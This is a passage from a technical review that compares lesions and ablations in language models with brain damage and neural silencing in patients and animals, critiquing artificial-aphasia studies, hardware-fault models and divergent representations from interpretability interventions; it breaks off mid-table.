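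The outcome measure was a text-only version of the Western Aphasia Battery, a clinical test scored out of 100. Scores fell as the damage grew, and fell further than after damage to the same number of random units. When asked "How are you today?", OLMoE answered only "Yes" after damage to its Broca-linked experts, but replied normally after random damage.

Two features of the design weaken the comparison with patients. First, the undamaged models scored between 93.97 and 94.82, and the clinical threshold for aphasia is 93.8, so losing about one point was enough for a "diagnosis". Second, the control units were chosen at random and matched the targeted units only in number. Units with large weights and gradients may matter for all language, so damaging them could do more harm than damaging random units even if they had nothing to do with aphasia. A control set with equally high scores on transcripts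 from healthy speakers would help to show whether the targeted units are related to aphasia specifically or to language in general.

In *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, from May 2026, researchers damaged every kind of component and compared all the resulting symptoms with those of people, rather than looking for units linked to a type of aphasia. They used five models of about a billion weights each. In one layer at a time, they set to zero 25, 50, 75 or 100 per cent of the weights in one of seven matrices, four of which belong to the attention heads and three to the feed-forward blocks. Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, checked for symptoms in the 112,426 resulting texts and in 6,000 texts from human speakers, five sixths of whom had aphasia.

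The table shows how often an average symptom in each category appeared:

| Category of symptom | Human speakers | Damaged language models |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning | 17.6% | 4.4% |
| Grammar | 18.5% | 1.1% |
| Fluency | 13.9% | 1.4% |
| Speech sounds | 4.4% | 0.2% |
| Repetition, stock phrases and straying off topic | 15.1% | 32.3% |

The symptoms also combined differently in the models than in people. In a subset that human specialists annotated, 33 pairs of symptoms tended to occur together in people but only three in the models. Fifty of the 306 human texts fitted the definition of a classical syndrome, but none of the 255 model texts did. The researchers confirmed that some artificial lesions look more like one type of human aphasia than another, but judged the differences between the models and people to be much larger than the similarities.

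The last row of the table is the least reliable. The researchers always selected the most probable next token, which encourages endless repetition. In one model, repetition caused by damage to a feed-forward matrix disappeared when they sampled tokens more randomly and penalised repeated words. Resampling the human collections and the models gave an interval for the last row that was consistent with no difference, while the first four differences remained.

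This study controls for the method of damage more thoroughly than the January study does. Besides replacing weights with their means, the researchers tested whether attention and feed-forward lesions had different symptoms only because one type did more harm. They paired 96 feed-forward lesions in two models with attention lesions that changed the next-token distribution by nearly the same KL divergence. The symptom profiles still differed by a median of 28.3 percentage points (the straight-line distance between the two lists of symptom rates). When the researchers also matched the lesions on the change in the model's final internal state, the median difference was 27.2 points. The type of component therefore affects the symptoms even when the size of the disturbance is about equal.

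Model size also affected the results. In a model with 7 billion weights, destroying a matrix in a single layer produced no detectable symptoms, so the researchers had to damage several layers at once to produce any. Damaging one layer can therefore have different effects in models of different sizes, just as a brain lesion of one cubic centimetre would be far more severe in a mouse than in a human.

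### A patient-by-patient match

The largest comparison with individual patients is *Lesioned Multimodal Language Models Reproduce Aphasic Picture-Naming Patterns*. It used data from 278 people with aphasia who had named the 175 pictures of the Philadelphia Naming Test. Each response falls into one of seven categories. For a picture of a butterfly, these are:

- correct: "butterfly"
- semantic error: "moth"
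- formal error, a real word that only sounds similar: "buttercup"
- mixed error, similar in both sound and meaning: "dragonfly"
- unrelated word: "table"
- neologism, an invented word: "flitterfly"
- no response, which includes descriptions and statements such as "I don't know"

The researchers gave the same pictures to LLaVA 1.6, a model that accepts images and text. The undamaged model named 158 of them correctly, so they used only those and scaled the results up to 175. They damaged one of the model's 40 language layers at a time. In that layer, they selected between 10 and 100 per cent of the units and multiplied each of those units' weights by $1 + \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is a random number with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$ between 1.1 and 2.0. This gave 4,000 settings. They ran each setting with 50 random choices of units and noise, then searched the results for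 the best match to each patient.

The search found a damaged model that matched all seven categories for 79.5 per cent of the patients, and one that matched at least six for 97.8 per cent. A model matched a patient in a category if its count was within a tolerance based on how much people's results vary between two sittings of the test. The tolerance for neologisms (invented words) was about 23 responses, although the average patient produced only 14. A model that produced no neologisms would count as matching, in that category, every patient who produced 23 or fewer.

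An earlier phase of the project compared weight noise on 81 patients with two other methods, which the supplement calls "ablation" and "zero perturbation". Noise matched all seven categories for 64.3 per cent of patients, ablation for 44.9 per cent and zero perturbation for 35.5 per cent. A second breakdown in the supplement gives lower figures in the same order. The number of patients with at least six matches also varied least for noise across random choices of units. The standard deviation was 5.3 per cent of the mean for noise, 9.5 per cent for ablation and 23.6 per cent for zero perturbation. The researchers conclude that noise is the most biologically plausible of the three because it degrades the model gradually.

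The comparison is weaker than these figures suggest. The supplement describes both ablation and zeroing as setting the selected weights to zero, and calls the distinction mainly computational. Two methods that silence the same units completely should give the same results, but these differ by 9.4 percentage points, about half the gap between noise and ablation. The researchers also used ten random choices for noise, six for ablation and nine for zeroing. The search can adjust the strength of noise but not of ablation or zeroing, so noise offers more distinct settings from which to pick a match.

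The noise is not especially gentle either. A weight changes sign whenever $\varepsilon$ is below −1, which happens to 18 per cent of the selected weights at the lowest noise level and to 31 per cent at the highest. The typical (root-mean-square) size of the selected weights grows by a factor of

$$\sqrt{1+\sigma^2}$$

or between 1.5 and 2.2. Damage of this kind turns many excitatory connections into inhibitory ones and makes the damaged part's connections stronger on average. Neither is an obvious description of what a stroke does. The better match may simply reflect the fact that noise produces a greater variety of wrong answers than silence does.

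### From matching errors to a shared mechanism

The argument in *Stroke Lesions as a Rosetta Stone for Language Model Interpretability* that matching errors point to related computations is only as strong as the ratio

$$\frac{P(\text{match} \mid \text{shared mechanism})}{P(\text{match} \mid \text{different mechanisms})}$$

A match is strong evidence of a shared mechanism if it would be unlikely without one. If a flexible search would find a match anyway, the likelihood ratio is close to 1 and the match is almost no evidence of one.

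The search in *Lesioned Multimodal Language Models Reproduce Aphasic Picture-Naming Patterns* covered 200,000 sets of results for each patient. Here is how the success rate depends on the amount of searching:

| How the researchers chose the damaged model | At least six categories | All seven |
|---|---|---|
| Best of 4,000 settings and 50 random choices of units | 97.8% | 79.5% |
| Best of 4,000 settings, one random choice of units | 90.9% | 65.9% |
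| The patient's best setting, median of 50 random choices | 55.8% | 37.4% |
| Best of five settings drawn at random | 34.9% | Not reported |
| One setting drawn at random | 13.4% | Not reported |

The third row is the fairest summary of what a given setting does, and it is less than half the headline figure for all seven categories. Even that row benefits from the search, because the researchers had already chosen the setting to suit the patient.

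As a chance baseline, the researchers generated artificial error profiles from the statistics of the model's output and checked how often the best of five would match a patient. When a match required agreement on five or more categories, the artificial profiles did about as well (63.4 per cent) as real output from the damaged model (62.7 per cent). When it required six or more, the real output did better, by 34.9 to 25.8 per cent. This suggests that the way errors combine in the damaged model contributes to the match, but the meaning of the nine-point advantage depends on how the researchers made the artificial profiles, which the main text and the supplement describe differently. According to the main text, they sampled each category independently, which destroys any relationship between the categories, but according to the supplement, they preserved the correlations.

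More importantly, a baseline with five attempts can't show what a search with 200,000 would find by chance. Suppose that a random profile has one chance in 10,000 of matching a certain patient. Five independent attempts would have a 0.05 per cent chance of producing a match and 4,000 would have a 33 per cent chance, while 200,000 would almost certainly produce one. The study reports no baseline for a full search, and none for all seven categories.

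Different damage settings can also fit the same patient about equally well. One patient's errors matched damage to 30 per cent of layer 34 and, nearly as well, milder damage to 10 per cent of layer 10. The location of the artificial damage is therefore weak evidence of what is wrong with the patient. The choice of units within a layer also made little difference, whereas the effects of a real focal lesion depend largely on where it is. When the researchers damaged the units that responded most during picture naming, they matched 58.3 per cent of patients in at least six categories, compared with 59.4 per cent when they chose units at random.

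The model most clearly failed to reproduce patients' formal errors, such as "buttercup" for "butterfly". These made up at most about 3.5 per cent of its responses when averaged over layers, and 8.4 per cent in the most susceptible layer at the middle level of damage, compared with an average of 38 per cent among patients who mainly make this kind of error. Four of the six patients whom the search failed to match in at least six categories belonged to this group. The researchers explain that the model doesn't organise its vocabulary by sound, so damage can make it produce a non-word that resembles the target, but rarely a real word that does.

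A plausible cause of this failure is that people retrieve words partly by their sounds, while a model trained on written text has little reason to do so. The errors differ where the two systems are known to differ, which makes the matches in other categories somewhat more interesting. But the failure also counts against the idea that naming as a whole works the same way in both. The researchers warn that "a correspondence of outputs does not imply a correspondence of mechanisms", although they also present damaged models as possible "digital twins" of patients.

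A separate reason for caution is that four kinds of damage to the tea-and-coffee network caused the same errors. It was impossible to tell from the errors which kind had occurred, even though the network was otherwise the same. Inferring the mechanism from the errors is even harder when the two systems have little in common.

Correctly predicting new data would be better evidence than matching the data used to choose the damage. Researchers could choose the damage that best fits a patient's naming errors, leave it unchanged, and test whether the model also predicts the patient's ability to repeat sentences or understand speech. The naming study did not attempt this. A model could pass such a test without working like a brain, but its success would be much harder to attribute to the search for the best-fitting damage.

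### Time since the injury

The patients in the naming study had their strokes an average of 3.9 years before the test, and in one case more than 19 years before. The researchers damaged LLaVA and tested it at once, with no opportunity to relearn. The comparison is therefore between a person who has had years to adapt and a model in the first moment after an injury. This is true of most ablation experiments, because the weights stay fixed. (In animals, researchers can choose between permanent lesions and temporary silencing, which raises a related problem.)

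Relearning can change both the size and the pattern of a deficit. *Lesioned Multimodal Language Models Reproduce Aphasic Picture-Naming Patterns* reports that another team partly restored a damaged language model's abilities by retraining its surviving parts. Guest and colleagues describe more recent work that attributes the difference between semantic dementia and herpes encephalitis to damage to different pathways and to what the network relearns afterwards, whereas earlier work relied on the type of damage alone.

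A realistic simulation would also have to copy the pace of the disease. To imitate a stroke, a researcher could damage the network once and then retrain it. To imitate a degenerative disease, the researcher could remove a few connections, retrain the network briefly, and repeat the cycle many times. The two networks might end up missing the same number of connections but have quite different abilities. An ablation without retraining measures how much the network depended on the lost part at the time, while the deficit that remains after retraining also depends on how well the other parts can replace it. Testing a patient years after the damage provides evidence about this remaining deficit.

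### Faults in the hardware

Artificial networks also have natural failures, because they run on physical chips. In a stuck-at-zero fault, a memory cell returns 0 whatever value the computer tries to store in it. If every bit of a stored weight has this fault, the weight is exactly zero. A failed circuit can also deliver a zero in place of a unit's activation. In these cases, zero ablation reproduces the damage exactly.

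Another common fault flips a single bit from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0, for example when a stray particle strikes a memory chip. The result depends heavily on which bit it is. Many networks store each weight as a 16-bit number with one bit for the sign $s$, five for the exponent $e$ and ten for the fraction $f$:

$$w = (-1)^s \times 2^{\,e-15} \times \left(1 + \frac{f}{1024}\right)$$

A weight of 0.5 has $s = 0$, $e = 14$ and $f = 0$. Flipping one of its bits has these effects:

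| Flipped bit | New weight |
|---|---|
| Lowest bit of the fraction | 0.5005 |
| Highest bit of the fraction | 0.75 |
| Sign | −0.5 |
| Lowest bit of the exponent | 1 |
| Second-highest bit of the exponent | 0.002 |
| Highest bit of the exponent | 32,768 |

None of the 16 possible bit flips turns a weight of 0.5 into exactly zero. One comes close, most change the weight only slightly, and one makes it 65,536 times larger. A network that keeps working after every zero ablation could still fail after that last flip. By contrast, a common 8-bit format stores whole numbers from −128 to 127 and multiplies them by a fixed scale, so no single flip can change the stored number by more than 128. A flip in this format can also produce an exact zero, for instance by clearing the only 1 in the binary form of 64.

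Researchers usually choose which units to ablate by their function, whereas a hardware fault occurs at a physical location. Ablating random units is therefore a better model of scattered faults than ablating the most important ones. But if the same circuit calculates many units in turn, one permanent fault can affect all of them. A flipped bit in an activation lasts only until the network processes its next input, while one in a weight lasts until the computer reloads the weights.

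For an engineer who wants to know how reliable a system is, the expected damage is

$$\sum_i p_i E_i$$

where $p_i$ is the probability of fault $i$ and $E_i$ is its effect on the output. If the faults are rare enough to occur one at a time, zero ablation supplies the right $E_i$ for every stuck-at-zero fault, including any harm that comes from pushing the network into a state it never normally enters. In the rectifier example with a hidden pathway, zero ablation changed the output by an average of 8 and mean ablation by only 2/3. If a broken circuit holds the unit at zero, the output really does change by 8, and an engineer who relied on mean ablation would underestimate the harm by a factor of twelve.

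## Silencing and stimulation in animal brains

Neuroscientists who silence part of an animal's brain face the same objection as researchers who ablate artificial networks, because a change in behaviour may partly reflect the abnormal state of the remaining brain. With animals, however, researchers can silence the same region for a fraction of a second, for hours or permanently, and compare the results. The results often differ, and the differences help show what an effect size measures.

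### Lesions, drugs and light

Permanent lesions are the oldest method. *Methods matter* (Bell and Bultitude, 2018) describes two common ways to make them. In an aspiration lesion, a surgeon removes the tissue by suction, which also tends to destroy fibres that only pass through it. In an excitotoxic lesion, the surgeon injects a toxin that overstimulates neurons until they die but can leave the passing fibres intact. After either operation, the animal needs a few days to a few weeks to recover before testing.

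The choice of lesion method can determine the result. When researchers removed the orbitofrontal cortex of monkeys by suction, the animals had trouble with reversal learning, in which they must relearn which object earns a reward. Rudebeck and colleagues instead killed the neurons there with injections and found no such impairment. When they used suction on a small part of the region, chosen to cut the passing fibres, the impairment returned. By cutting these fibres, the suction lesions had violated the condition that an intervention affect the outcome only through its target. After either kind of lesion, though, monkeys kept choosing a food they had just eaten their fill of.

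Muscimol is a drug that activates the receptors for GABA, the brain's main inhibitory transmitter. A tiny injection takes 10 to 20 minutes to silence the surrounding neurons fully and wears off after a few hours. Optogenetics is faster. Researchers give neurons a gene for a light-sensitive protein, usually with a virus, and shine light on them. Depending on the protein, the light makes the cells fire or stops them from firing, with a precision of milliseconds. To silence a region, researchers can inhibit its excitatory neurons directly or activate the inhibitory neurons around them.

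These reversible methods rarely reduce activity to exactly zero. Quintana, Bounds and colleagues (2025, *Dissociating instructive from permissive roles of brain circuits*) recorded from the primary visual cortex (V1) of mice while silencing it with light. Brief illumination reduced the neurons' activity by 83 per cent on average, and 40 minutes of continuous illumination by 76 per cent. Slonina, Poole and Bizley (2022, *What can we learn from inactivation studies?*) warn that other regions may respond to this residual activity as if it were valid input, even if it no longer carries information about the stimulus. Li and Janson call this kind of harm in artificial networks spoofing.

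### A song that came back

In *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations*, Otchy, Wolff and colleagues (2015) silenced brain regions that animals were known to be able to do without. They first studied rats that had learned to press a lever twice, 700 milliseconds apart, for a reward. Rats can still perform this skill 5 to 10 days after surgery to remove the motor cortex. But injecting the silencing drug muscimol into the motor cortex severely disrupted the skill in five rats, although the drug directly affected a much smaller volume than the lesions had removed. One rat that had both treatments did badly on the lowest dose of muscimol but performed normally ten days after a lesion. Activating the motor cortex with light also disrupted the skill, even though the same light caused no visible movement in a resting rat.

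In zebra finches, a small brain region called Nif sends excitatory signals to HVC, a region thought to generate the timing of the song. Five birds with Nif lesions on both sides sang normally when they resumed singing two days after surgery. Five other birds received muscimol, a drug that temporarily silences neurons, in Nif. They usually sang within 20 minutes, but their songs resembled the babbling of young birds or of adults without HVC. To test whether the drug might have acted by leaking into HVC, Otchy and colleagues injected the same dose slightly above Nif, closer to HVC, and the songs did not change.

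They then destroyed Nif on one side while recording from HVC, to observe the first hours after a lesion. In the four birds that lost more than 80 per cent of Nif on that side, HVC's background activity collapsed and recovered over several hours. Some of the birds' first songs after the lesion were badly degraded, but the song was reliably back to normal by the second day. By the third day, HVC's activity during singing differed from its original pattern by no more than the usual drift in such recordings. The more of Nif the lesion had destroyed, the more HVC's activity had changed, which suggests that the change was caused by the loss of Nif's input rather than by the electric current used to make the lesion.

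Suppose an HVC neuron fires if its total input reaches 10. It receives 8 from the previous neuron in a chain and 4 from Nif, so it fires. Without Nif it receives only 8, so it stays silent and the chain breaks. If the neuron then lowers its threshold to 7, as neurons may do when they have fired too little, the chain works again without Nif. Otchy and colleagues simulated such a chain and found that removing Nif's input slowed the simulated song and often cut it short, until the neurons readjusted. The lesioned birds' songs went through the same changes. This supports the idea that the birds recovered because their neurons readjusted, though other mechanisms could produce a similar recovery.

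In this example, replacing Nif's input with a steady 4 would have no effect. This would be the counterpart of mean ablation, and the contrast with silencing would resemble what Sun and colleagues found for massive activations in language models. Otchy and colleagues did not try this replacement in birds. They call a region permissive if other regions need its activity to work but get no essential information from it, and instructive if it supplies information or computation that the behaviour requires. Their results suggest that Nif is permissive for singing a song the bird has already learned. It is probably instructive for learning, since young birds need it to learn a song by imitation.

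A briefer disturbance of the same connection may leave the song unchanged. In *Holistic Motor Control of Zebra Finch Song Syllable Sequences*, researchers gave Nif's nerve endings in HVC a light-sensitive protein, then shone light on them for 200 milliseconds. The light changed HVC's activity in anaesthetised birds but caused no detectable change in the song of four singing birds. This is consistent with the muscimol result, because the light affected only some of the endings and for a much shorter time.

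Many experiments would not reveal an off-target effect like the one in HVC. Researchers do not typically combine optogenetics with neural recordings, and when they do, they often record only at the illuminated site (Watkins de Jong et al., 2023).

### When another region takes over

Temporary and permanent silencing can also give different results because the brain finds another way to do the task. In monkeys, the frontal eye field in the cortex and the superior colliculus in the midbrain can both trigger rapid eye movements, and each has its own connection to the brainstem circuits that move the eyes. According to Bell and Bultitude, permanent damage to either region alone impairs eye movements only briefly, while damage to both has lasting effects. This suggests two independent routes, either of which is enough.

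Temporary inactivation gave a different result. Researchers inactivated the superior colliculus with lidocaine, a local anaesthetic, and then electrically stimulated the frontal eye field. If the routes were independent, the stimulation should have moved the eyes as usual. It failed to move them in about half of the cases, and in the rest the eyes landed in abnormally variable places. Bell and Bultitude conclude that one region can compensate for the loss of the other, but only after a delay. However, the experiments differ in more than duration. This one measured movements that the researchers evoked with a current, not movements that the monkey chose to make. Silencing the colliculus may also have deprived the brainstem of input that it needs in order to respond to any signal, much as silencing Nif disabled HVC.

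In people, permanent damage and temporary disruption of the same brain area can even have opposite effects. Bell and Bultitude mention that patients with permanent damage to the frontal eye field are worse at suppressing unwanted eye movements, while temporarily disrupting the area with magnetic pulses improved this ability.

Quintana and colleagues designed an experiment to distinguish a permissive region from one whose work other regions can take over. They trained 13 mice to detect faint visual patterns and silenced V1 in three stages:

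1. *Silencing on a third of the trials.* The mice needed much higher contrast to detect the patterns on these trials.
2. *Silencing throughout every session for six days.* By the first full day, the mice's detection threshold was no longer reliably different from their threshold on normal trials.
3. *Silencing on a third of the trials again.* The deficit returned on the first day and eventually reached its original size.

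If V1 were merely permissive, downstream regions should have adjusted during the second stage and stopped depending on it, so the third stage should have been harmless. If this adjustment had worn off between sessions, while V1 was active, the mice should have started each session of the second stage badly, but they did not. Quintana and colleagues conclude that mice normally use V1 for this task but can switch to other regions when it is unavailable.

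Another possible explanation is that V1 remained partly active, and the mice may have learned to respond to its weakened signal when the suppression was continuous. They could not easily do this when the suppression switched on and off between trials. This would produce all three results without any other region taking over. But it cannot fully account for the recovery, because other mice regained much of their ability in the week after losing V1 entirely.

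Here is how the two kinds of silencing compare in these and similar experiments:

| Region and task | Temporary silencing | Permanent lesion |
|---|---|---|
| Motor cortex, timed lever presses in rats | Severe deficit | No deficit after 5 to 10 days |
| Nif, song in zebra finches | Severe deficit | No deficit after 2 days |
| Superior colliculus, eye movements in monkeys | Evoked movements often absent, otherwise inaccurate | Brief deficit |
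| V1, faint patterns in mice | Severe deficit | Substantial but incomplete recovery within about a week |
| Barrel cortex, a whisker task in rodents | Deficit | Full recovery in about 2 days, with practice |
| Auditory cortex, pure tones in mice | Deficit lasts through hours of silencing | Recovery within hours |

The last row is puzzling because the silencing lasted as long as the lesioned mice took to recover. Quintana and colleagues suggest that lesions may trigger compensation in a way that silencing does not. If so, prolonged silencing differs from a lesion in more than being reversible.

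### Bounds on a region's contribution

Both kinds of discrepancy follow the same pattern, a large deficit at first and a small one later, but they distort the effect size in opposite directions. Let $D$ be the loss of performance due to the missing contribution of the region itself, $O$ the temporary disruption of other regions, and $C$ the later compensation. If these simply add up,

$$\text{immediate deficit} = D + O \qquad\qquad \text{lasting deficit} = D - C$$

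Suppose that accuracy falls by 50 percentage points at first and is still 10 points below normal a month later. If the 40-point recovery is all disruption fading, the region normally contributes 10 points. If it is all compensation, the region contributes 50. The true contribution could be anywhere in that range, and only further evidence, such as a recording from HVC or a return to intermittent silencing, can narrow it. For Nif, $D$ seems to be close to zero and nearly all of the immediate deficit is $O$. For V1, the evidence suggests that both $D$ and $C$ are large.

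The lower bound holds only if the lesion damages nothing outside the target region. A lesion can violate this assumption by cutting fibres that pass through the region or by causing connected cells to die slowly. The mice that lost V1, for example, also lost many neurons in the part of the thalamus that sends it input. Such damage adds to the lasting deficit and can make the region seem more important than it is.

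An ablated artificial network with fixed weights provides only the immediate measurement.

The severity of a deficit also depends on how much tissue researchers silence and whether the animal has an easier way to solve the task. Slonina and colleagues reviewed work on the auditory cortex and found that lesions in rodents left frequency discrimination intact or mildly impaired. Muscimol injected at four sites also impaired it mildly, but muscimol spread over the surface impaired it severely. When animals had to tell rising from falling tones, the deficit was severe if both tones covered exactly the same frequencies and mild if their ranges only partly overlapped. With partial overlap, the animals could listen for a frequency that occurred in only one of the tones. An experiment that allows such a shortcut will underestimate what the region contributes to the intended task.

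### Inside and outside the natural range

Shenoy and Kao (2021), in *Measurement, manipulation and modeling of brain-wide neural population dynamics*, offer a more precise account of what makes an intervention on a brain unnatural. In the simplest version, the activity of a population of neurons changes from one moment to the next according to

$$x(t+1) = A\,x(t) + B\,u(t)$$

where $x$ is the population's state, $u$ is the input from elsewhere, $B$ sets how that input affects the population, and $A$ describes how the circuit's own connections carry the state forward. Because neurons' activities are correlated, $x$ does not wander through every possible combination of firing rates. It stays on or near a much smaller set, which neuroscientists call a manifold.

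Suppose two neurons always fire at the same rate, somewhere between 5 and 20 spikes per second. Raising both from 10 to 15 keeps the pair within its natural patterns, but raising only one does not, even though each neuron is still firing at an ordinary rate. Shenoy and Kao say that electrical and optogenetic stimulation generally pushes neurons out of their natural patterns in this way unless researchers design it around those patterns, which requires exciting and inhibiting individual neurons with millisecond precision.

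Muscimol and lesions, by contrast, can change $A$. If $A$ is 0.5 and the input term is 5, the activity settles at 10. Pushing the activity up to 18 has only a passing effect, since the next values are 14, 12 and 11. Reducing $A$ to 0.2 makes the activity settle at 6.25 for as long as the change lasts. For a region downstream of the target, the input $u$ changes instead, which is how silencing Nif disturbed HVC.

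Even a single artificial spike can affect the surrounding network differently from a natural one. In *Decodability, sensitivity, and criticality measured through single-neuron perturbations*, Farrell and Toyoizumi (2026) discuss an experiment in which Ribeiro and colleagues used light to make individual neurons fire in living cortex. A decoder could identify the firing neuron from the activity of surrounding cells much more easily when light had caused the spike than when the spike was part of ongoing activity. Farrell and Toyoizumi suggest judging a perturbation by the path that activity normally takes as well as the set of states it visits. A natural pattern would then count as unnatural if it occurred at the wrong moment or in the wrong order.

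Unnatural stimulation can still be useful. Shenoy and Kao note that it can reveal dynamics that ordinary activity never explores.

### Pictures of what stimulation looks like

In *Perceptography unveils the causal contribution of inferior temporal cortex to visual perception*, Shahbazi, Ma and colleagues (2024) tried to find out what a monkey sees when its visual cortex is in such an artificial state. Two macaques looked at a picture that changed slightly for 150 milliseconds and then changed back. On half of the trials, light activated about a cubic millimetre of inferior temporal cortex, which is important for recognising objects, at the same time as the picture changed. The monkeys were rewarded for correctly reporting whether the stimulation had occurred.

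An image generator produced new alterations, and an optimisation program selected those that most often led the monkeys to report stimulation when there had been none. Random alterations fooled them on roughly 3 to 6 per cent of trials. After several rounds of selection, the best images fooled them about 70 per cent of the time, even though they missed a reward each time they made a mistake. These images, which the researchers call perceptograms, are therefore approximate pictures of what the stimulation looked like to the monkey.

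Most of the images look distorted. An object-detection program scored only 3 of 20 as natural, meaning that its confidence in the main object changed by less than 10 per cent and it detected no new object with more than 20 per cent confidence. In one of the more natural-looking images, the only change was that a dog had stuck out its tongue. Shahbazi and colleagues infer that stimulating this much tissue usually forces the brain out of its natural range of activity, but sometimes produces a meaningful change by chance.

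The inference is plausible but indirect, because the implant could not record neural activity. The researchers inferred the brain's state from the images, which they judged using an object-recognition program. An intact visual system can also respond to a distorted picture without any stimulation. With only 20 images, the true proportion of natural ones could be from about 3 to 38 per cent. It would also help to know how many random alterations of the same size would have passed the test.

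The experiment provides stronger evidence that the effect of an intervention depends on what the brain is already doing. Stimulating the same site during different pictures produced very different perceptograms, with few or no added objects in common. Stronger light led to larger changes in the image. A researcher asking how natural a stimulation is would therefore need to specify both its strength and the picture on the screen.

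### Silencing that normal activity can predict

If the effects of silencing came mainly from a general disturbance, a region's normal activity should predict them poorly. Rajalingham and DiCarlo (2019) tested this in *Reversible Inactivation of Different Millimeter-Scale Regions of Primate IT*. They injected muscimol at 25 sites in the IT cortex of two monkeys, silencing a region about 2.5 millimetres across each time. The monkeys had to tell pairs of objects apart, such as a dog and a bear.

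The outcome measure was d′, which expresses how well an observer can tell two objects apart, in units of the observer's own noise, with 0 meaning guesswork. On average, d′ fell by only 0.20 and accuracy by about 2 percentage points. But each site had its own pattern of deficits, affecting roughly a quarter of the object pairs. d′ fell by 0.44 for the pair that a site affected most, while the change for the least affected pair was not distinguishable from zero. The researchers identified these pairs from half of the trials and measured the deficits in the other half, so the difference is not just a result of selecting extreme values.

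At 11 of the sites, the researchers had also recorded nearby neurons while the monkeys simply looked at the objects. The deficits were largest for pairs of objects that these neurons distinguished well. Neither the strength of the neurons' responses nor recordings from distant sites predicted the deficits. This is good evidence that muscimol removed information the tissue normally supplies, even though the drug produced an unnatural state. The results don't rule out some disruption of other regions, but a general disturbance would be unlikely to affect those pairs most.

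The injection had a much larger effect on the most affected pair than it had on average, so a researcher who reported only the average would conclude that the tissue hardly matters for recognising objects.

### Which biological details a model needs

A standard image classifier cannot predict the result of an injection, because an injection affects nearby neurons and the classifier's units have no positions. In *Topographic Deep ANN Models Predict the Perceptual Effects*, Schrimpf, McGrath and colleagues (2024) arranged a network's units on a two-dimensional sheet and trained it both to classify images and to give neighbouring units similar responses. They then added modules that calculate how a dose of muscimol, a light or an electric current changes the activity of units at each distance from the target. They based these modules on measurements of neurons, without fitting anything to the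 animals' behaviour.

The model reproduced the main qualitative finding of each of the five experiments tested, including Rajalingham and DiCarlo's. With a random layout, it reproduced only one.

Layout affects how the damage from an injection is spread across objects. For example, an injection might silence ten neighbouring units out of 100, of which 20 respond to each of five objects. If units with the same preference sit together, the injection can remove half of the units for one object and none for the others. If they are scattered, it removes about two of the 20 for every object, a slight, uniform loss. The comparison does not completely isolate the effect of layout, because the control network was also trained without the spatial goal, which may have changed what its units respond to.

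These were tests against results that already existed. Mehrer, Lonnqvist and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Guided Microstimulation Steers Primate Visual Behavior*, used a similar model to choose new experiments. They matched positions on the model's sheet to electrodes in the IT cortex of two macaques, using the responses of both to 4,000 images. They represented the effect of an electric current on a unit at distance $d$ from the electrode as

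$$\Delta r(d) = \min(r_{\text{base}} + \gamma f,\; r_{\max})\; e^{-d/\lambda(I)}$$

where $r_{\text{base}}$ is a baseline of 30 spikes per second, $f$ is the frequency of the pulses, and $\gamma$ sets how much each increase in frequency adds. The limit $r_{\max}$ is 200 spikes per second, to prevent unrealistically high activity. The distance $\lambda$, at which the effect has fallen to 37 per cent, grows with the current $I$. The limit keeps each unit's rate plausible, but it does not keep the combination of rates within the natural range.

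The monkeys chose which of two images more closely resembled a sample, with and without stimulation. The model's predictions of how far stimulation would shift their choices correlated with the measured shifts at 0.53, accounting for about 28 per cent of the variation. The model also tended to overestimate the effects. In a second experiment, stimulation selected by the model shifted choices in the intended direction (p = 0.043), but only one monkey took part because the signals from the other's electrodes had deteriorated.

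A model can therefore be useful for choosing where to stimulate while being a poor guide to how much the behaviour will change.

When researchers disturb a patch of visual cortex, the biological details that seem to matter for predicting which tasks suffer are where neurons with similar preferences lie and how far the disturbance spreads. The models predicted this without simulating individual spikes. Predicting recovery requires a model that can readjust after a lesion, which Mehrer and colleagues' model couldn't do because its weights were frozen after training. The songbird simulation of Otchy and colleagues is far simpler and can't recognise anything, but its neurons change their own excitability, which was enough to restore the song.

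## Tests of whether the altered network still uses its normal mechanism

An intervention may push a network outside the normal range of its activations, and the altered network may then produce its output through a mechanism it never normally uses. This version of the biological plausibility objection does not depend on claims about brains, and it is easier to test than the versions that do, because anyone can record every activation in an artificial network on as many inputs as they like.

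### How far interventions stray

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, measured how far three common methods move a language model's internal state from its natural range:

- *Mean-difference patching* adds the difference between the average states under two conditions.
- *A sparse autoencoder* is a second network that rebuilds the state from a small number of features. Researchers then put the rebuilt state in place of the original.
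- *Distributed alignment search* (DAS) learns which part of a state to copy from another run. It adjusts a direction, or several, until copying that part produces the output that the researcher's hypothesis predicts.

Grant and colleagues' main measure was the earth mover's distance, which is roughly the least average distance that the altered states, treated as points, would have to move to match the natural ones. As a baseline, they measured the distance between two samples of natural states. All three methods produced distances above this baseline. They add that this alone does not make the methods invalid.

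They also proved that copying single units will eventually produce an unnatural state in most networks. The only exceptions are networks in which every combination of individually natural values is itself natural. For example, suppose two activations always lie within a distance of 1 from the origin. The states (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both natural, but copying the second value of (0, 1) into (1, 0) gives (1, 1), which is about 1.41 from the origin. The proof also covers resample ablation of single units.

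### Harmless and pernicious divergence

Moving activations outside their natural range does not always matter. If the next layer depends only on the sum of two activations, adding 5 to one and subtracting 5 from the other changes nothing downstream, however unusual the pair. Grant and colleagues call such divergence harmless, though whether it is depends on the claim. The change is irrelevant to a claim about the layer as a whole, but it would mislead a researcher who says that the first activation alone drives the next layer.

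Divergence is pernicious when it opens a hidden pathway, as zero ablation did in the earlier rectifier example, or when it prepares a change in behaviour that appears only in other contexts. Grant and colleagues constructed a small network to show how a standard method can do this. It has four activations, $h_1$ to $h_4$, which feed three rectifier units:

$$\begin{aligned} r_1 &= \mathrm{ReLU}(0.75h_1 + 0.25h_2 + 0.5h_4 - 0.5)\\ r_2 &= \mathrm{ReLU}(h_2 - 0.5)\\ r_3 &= \mathrm{ReLU}(h_1 + h_2 - h_3 - h_4)\end{aligned}$$

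The network answers "A" if its three outputs have a positive sum. Classes A and B each have two natural states. Mean-difference patching takes the average A state minus the average B state, which is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), and adds it to each B state.

| State | $r_1$ | $r_2$ | $r_3$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B: (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
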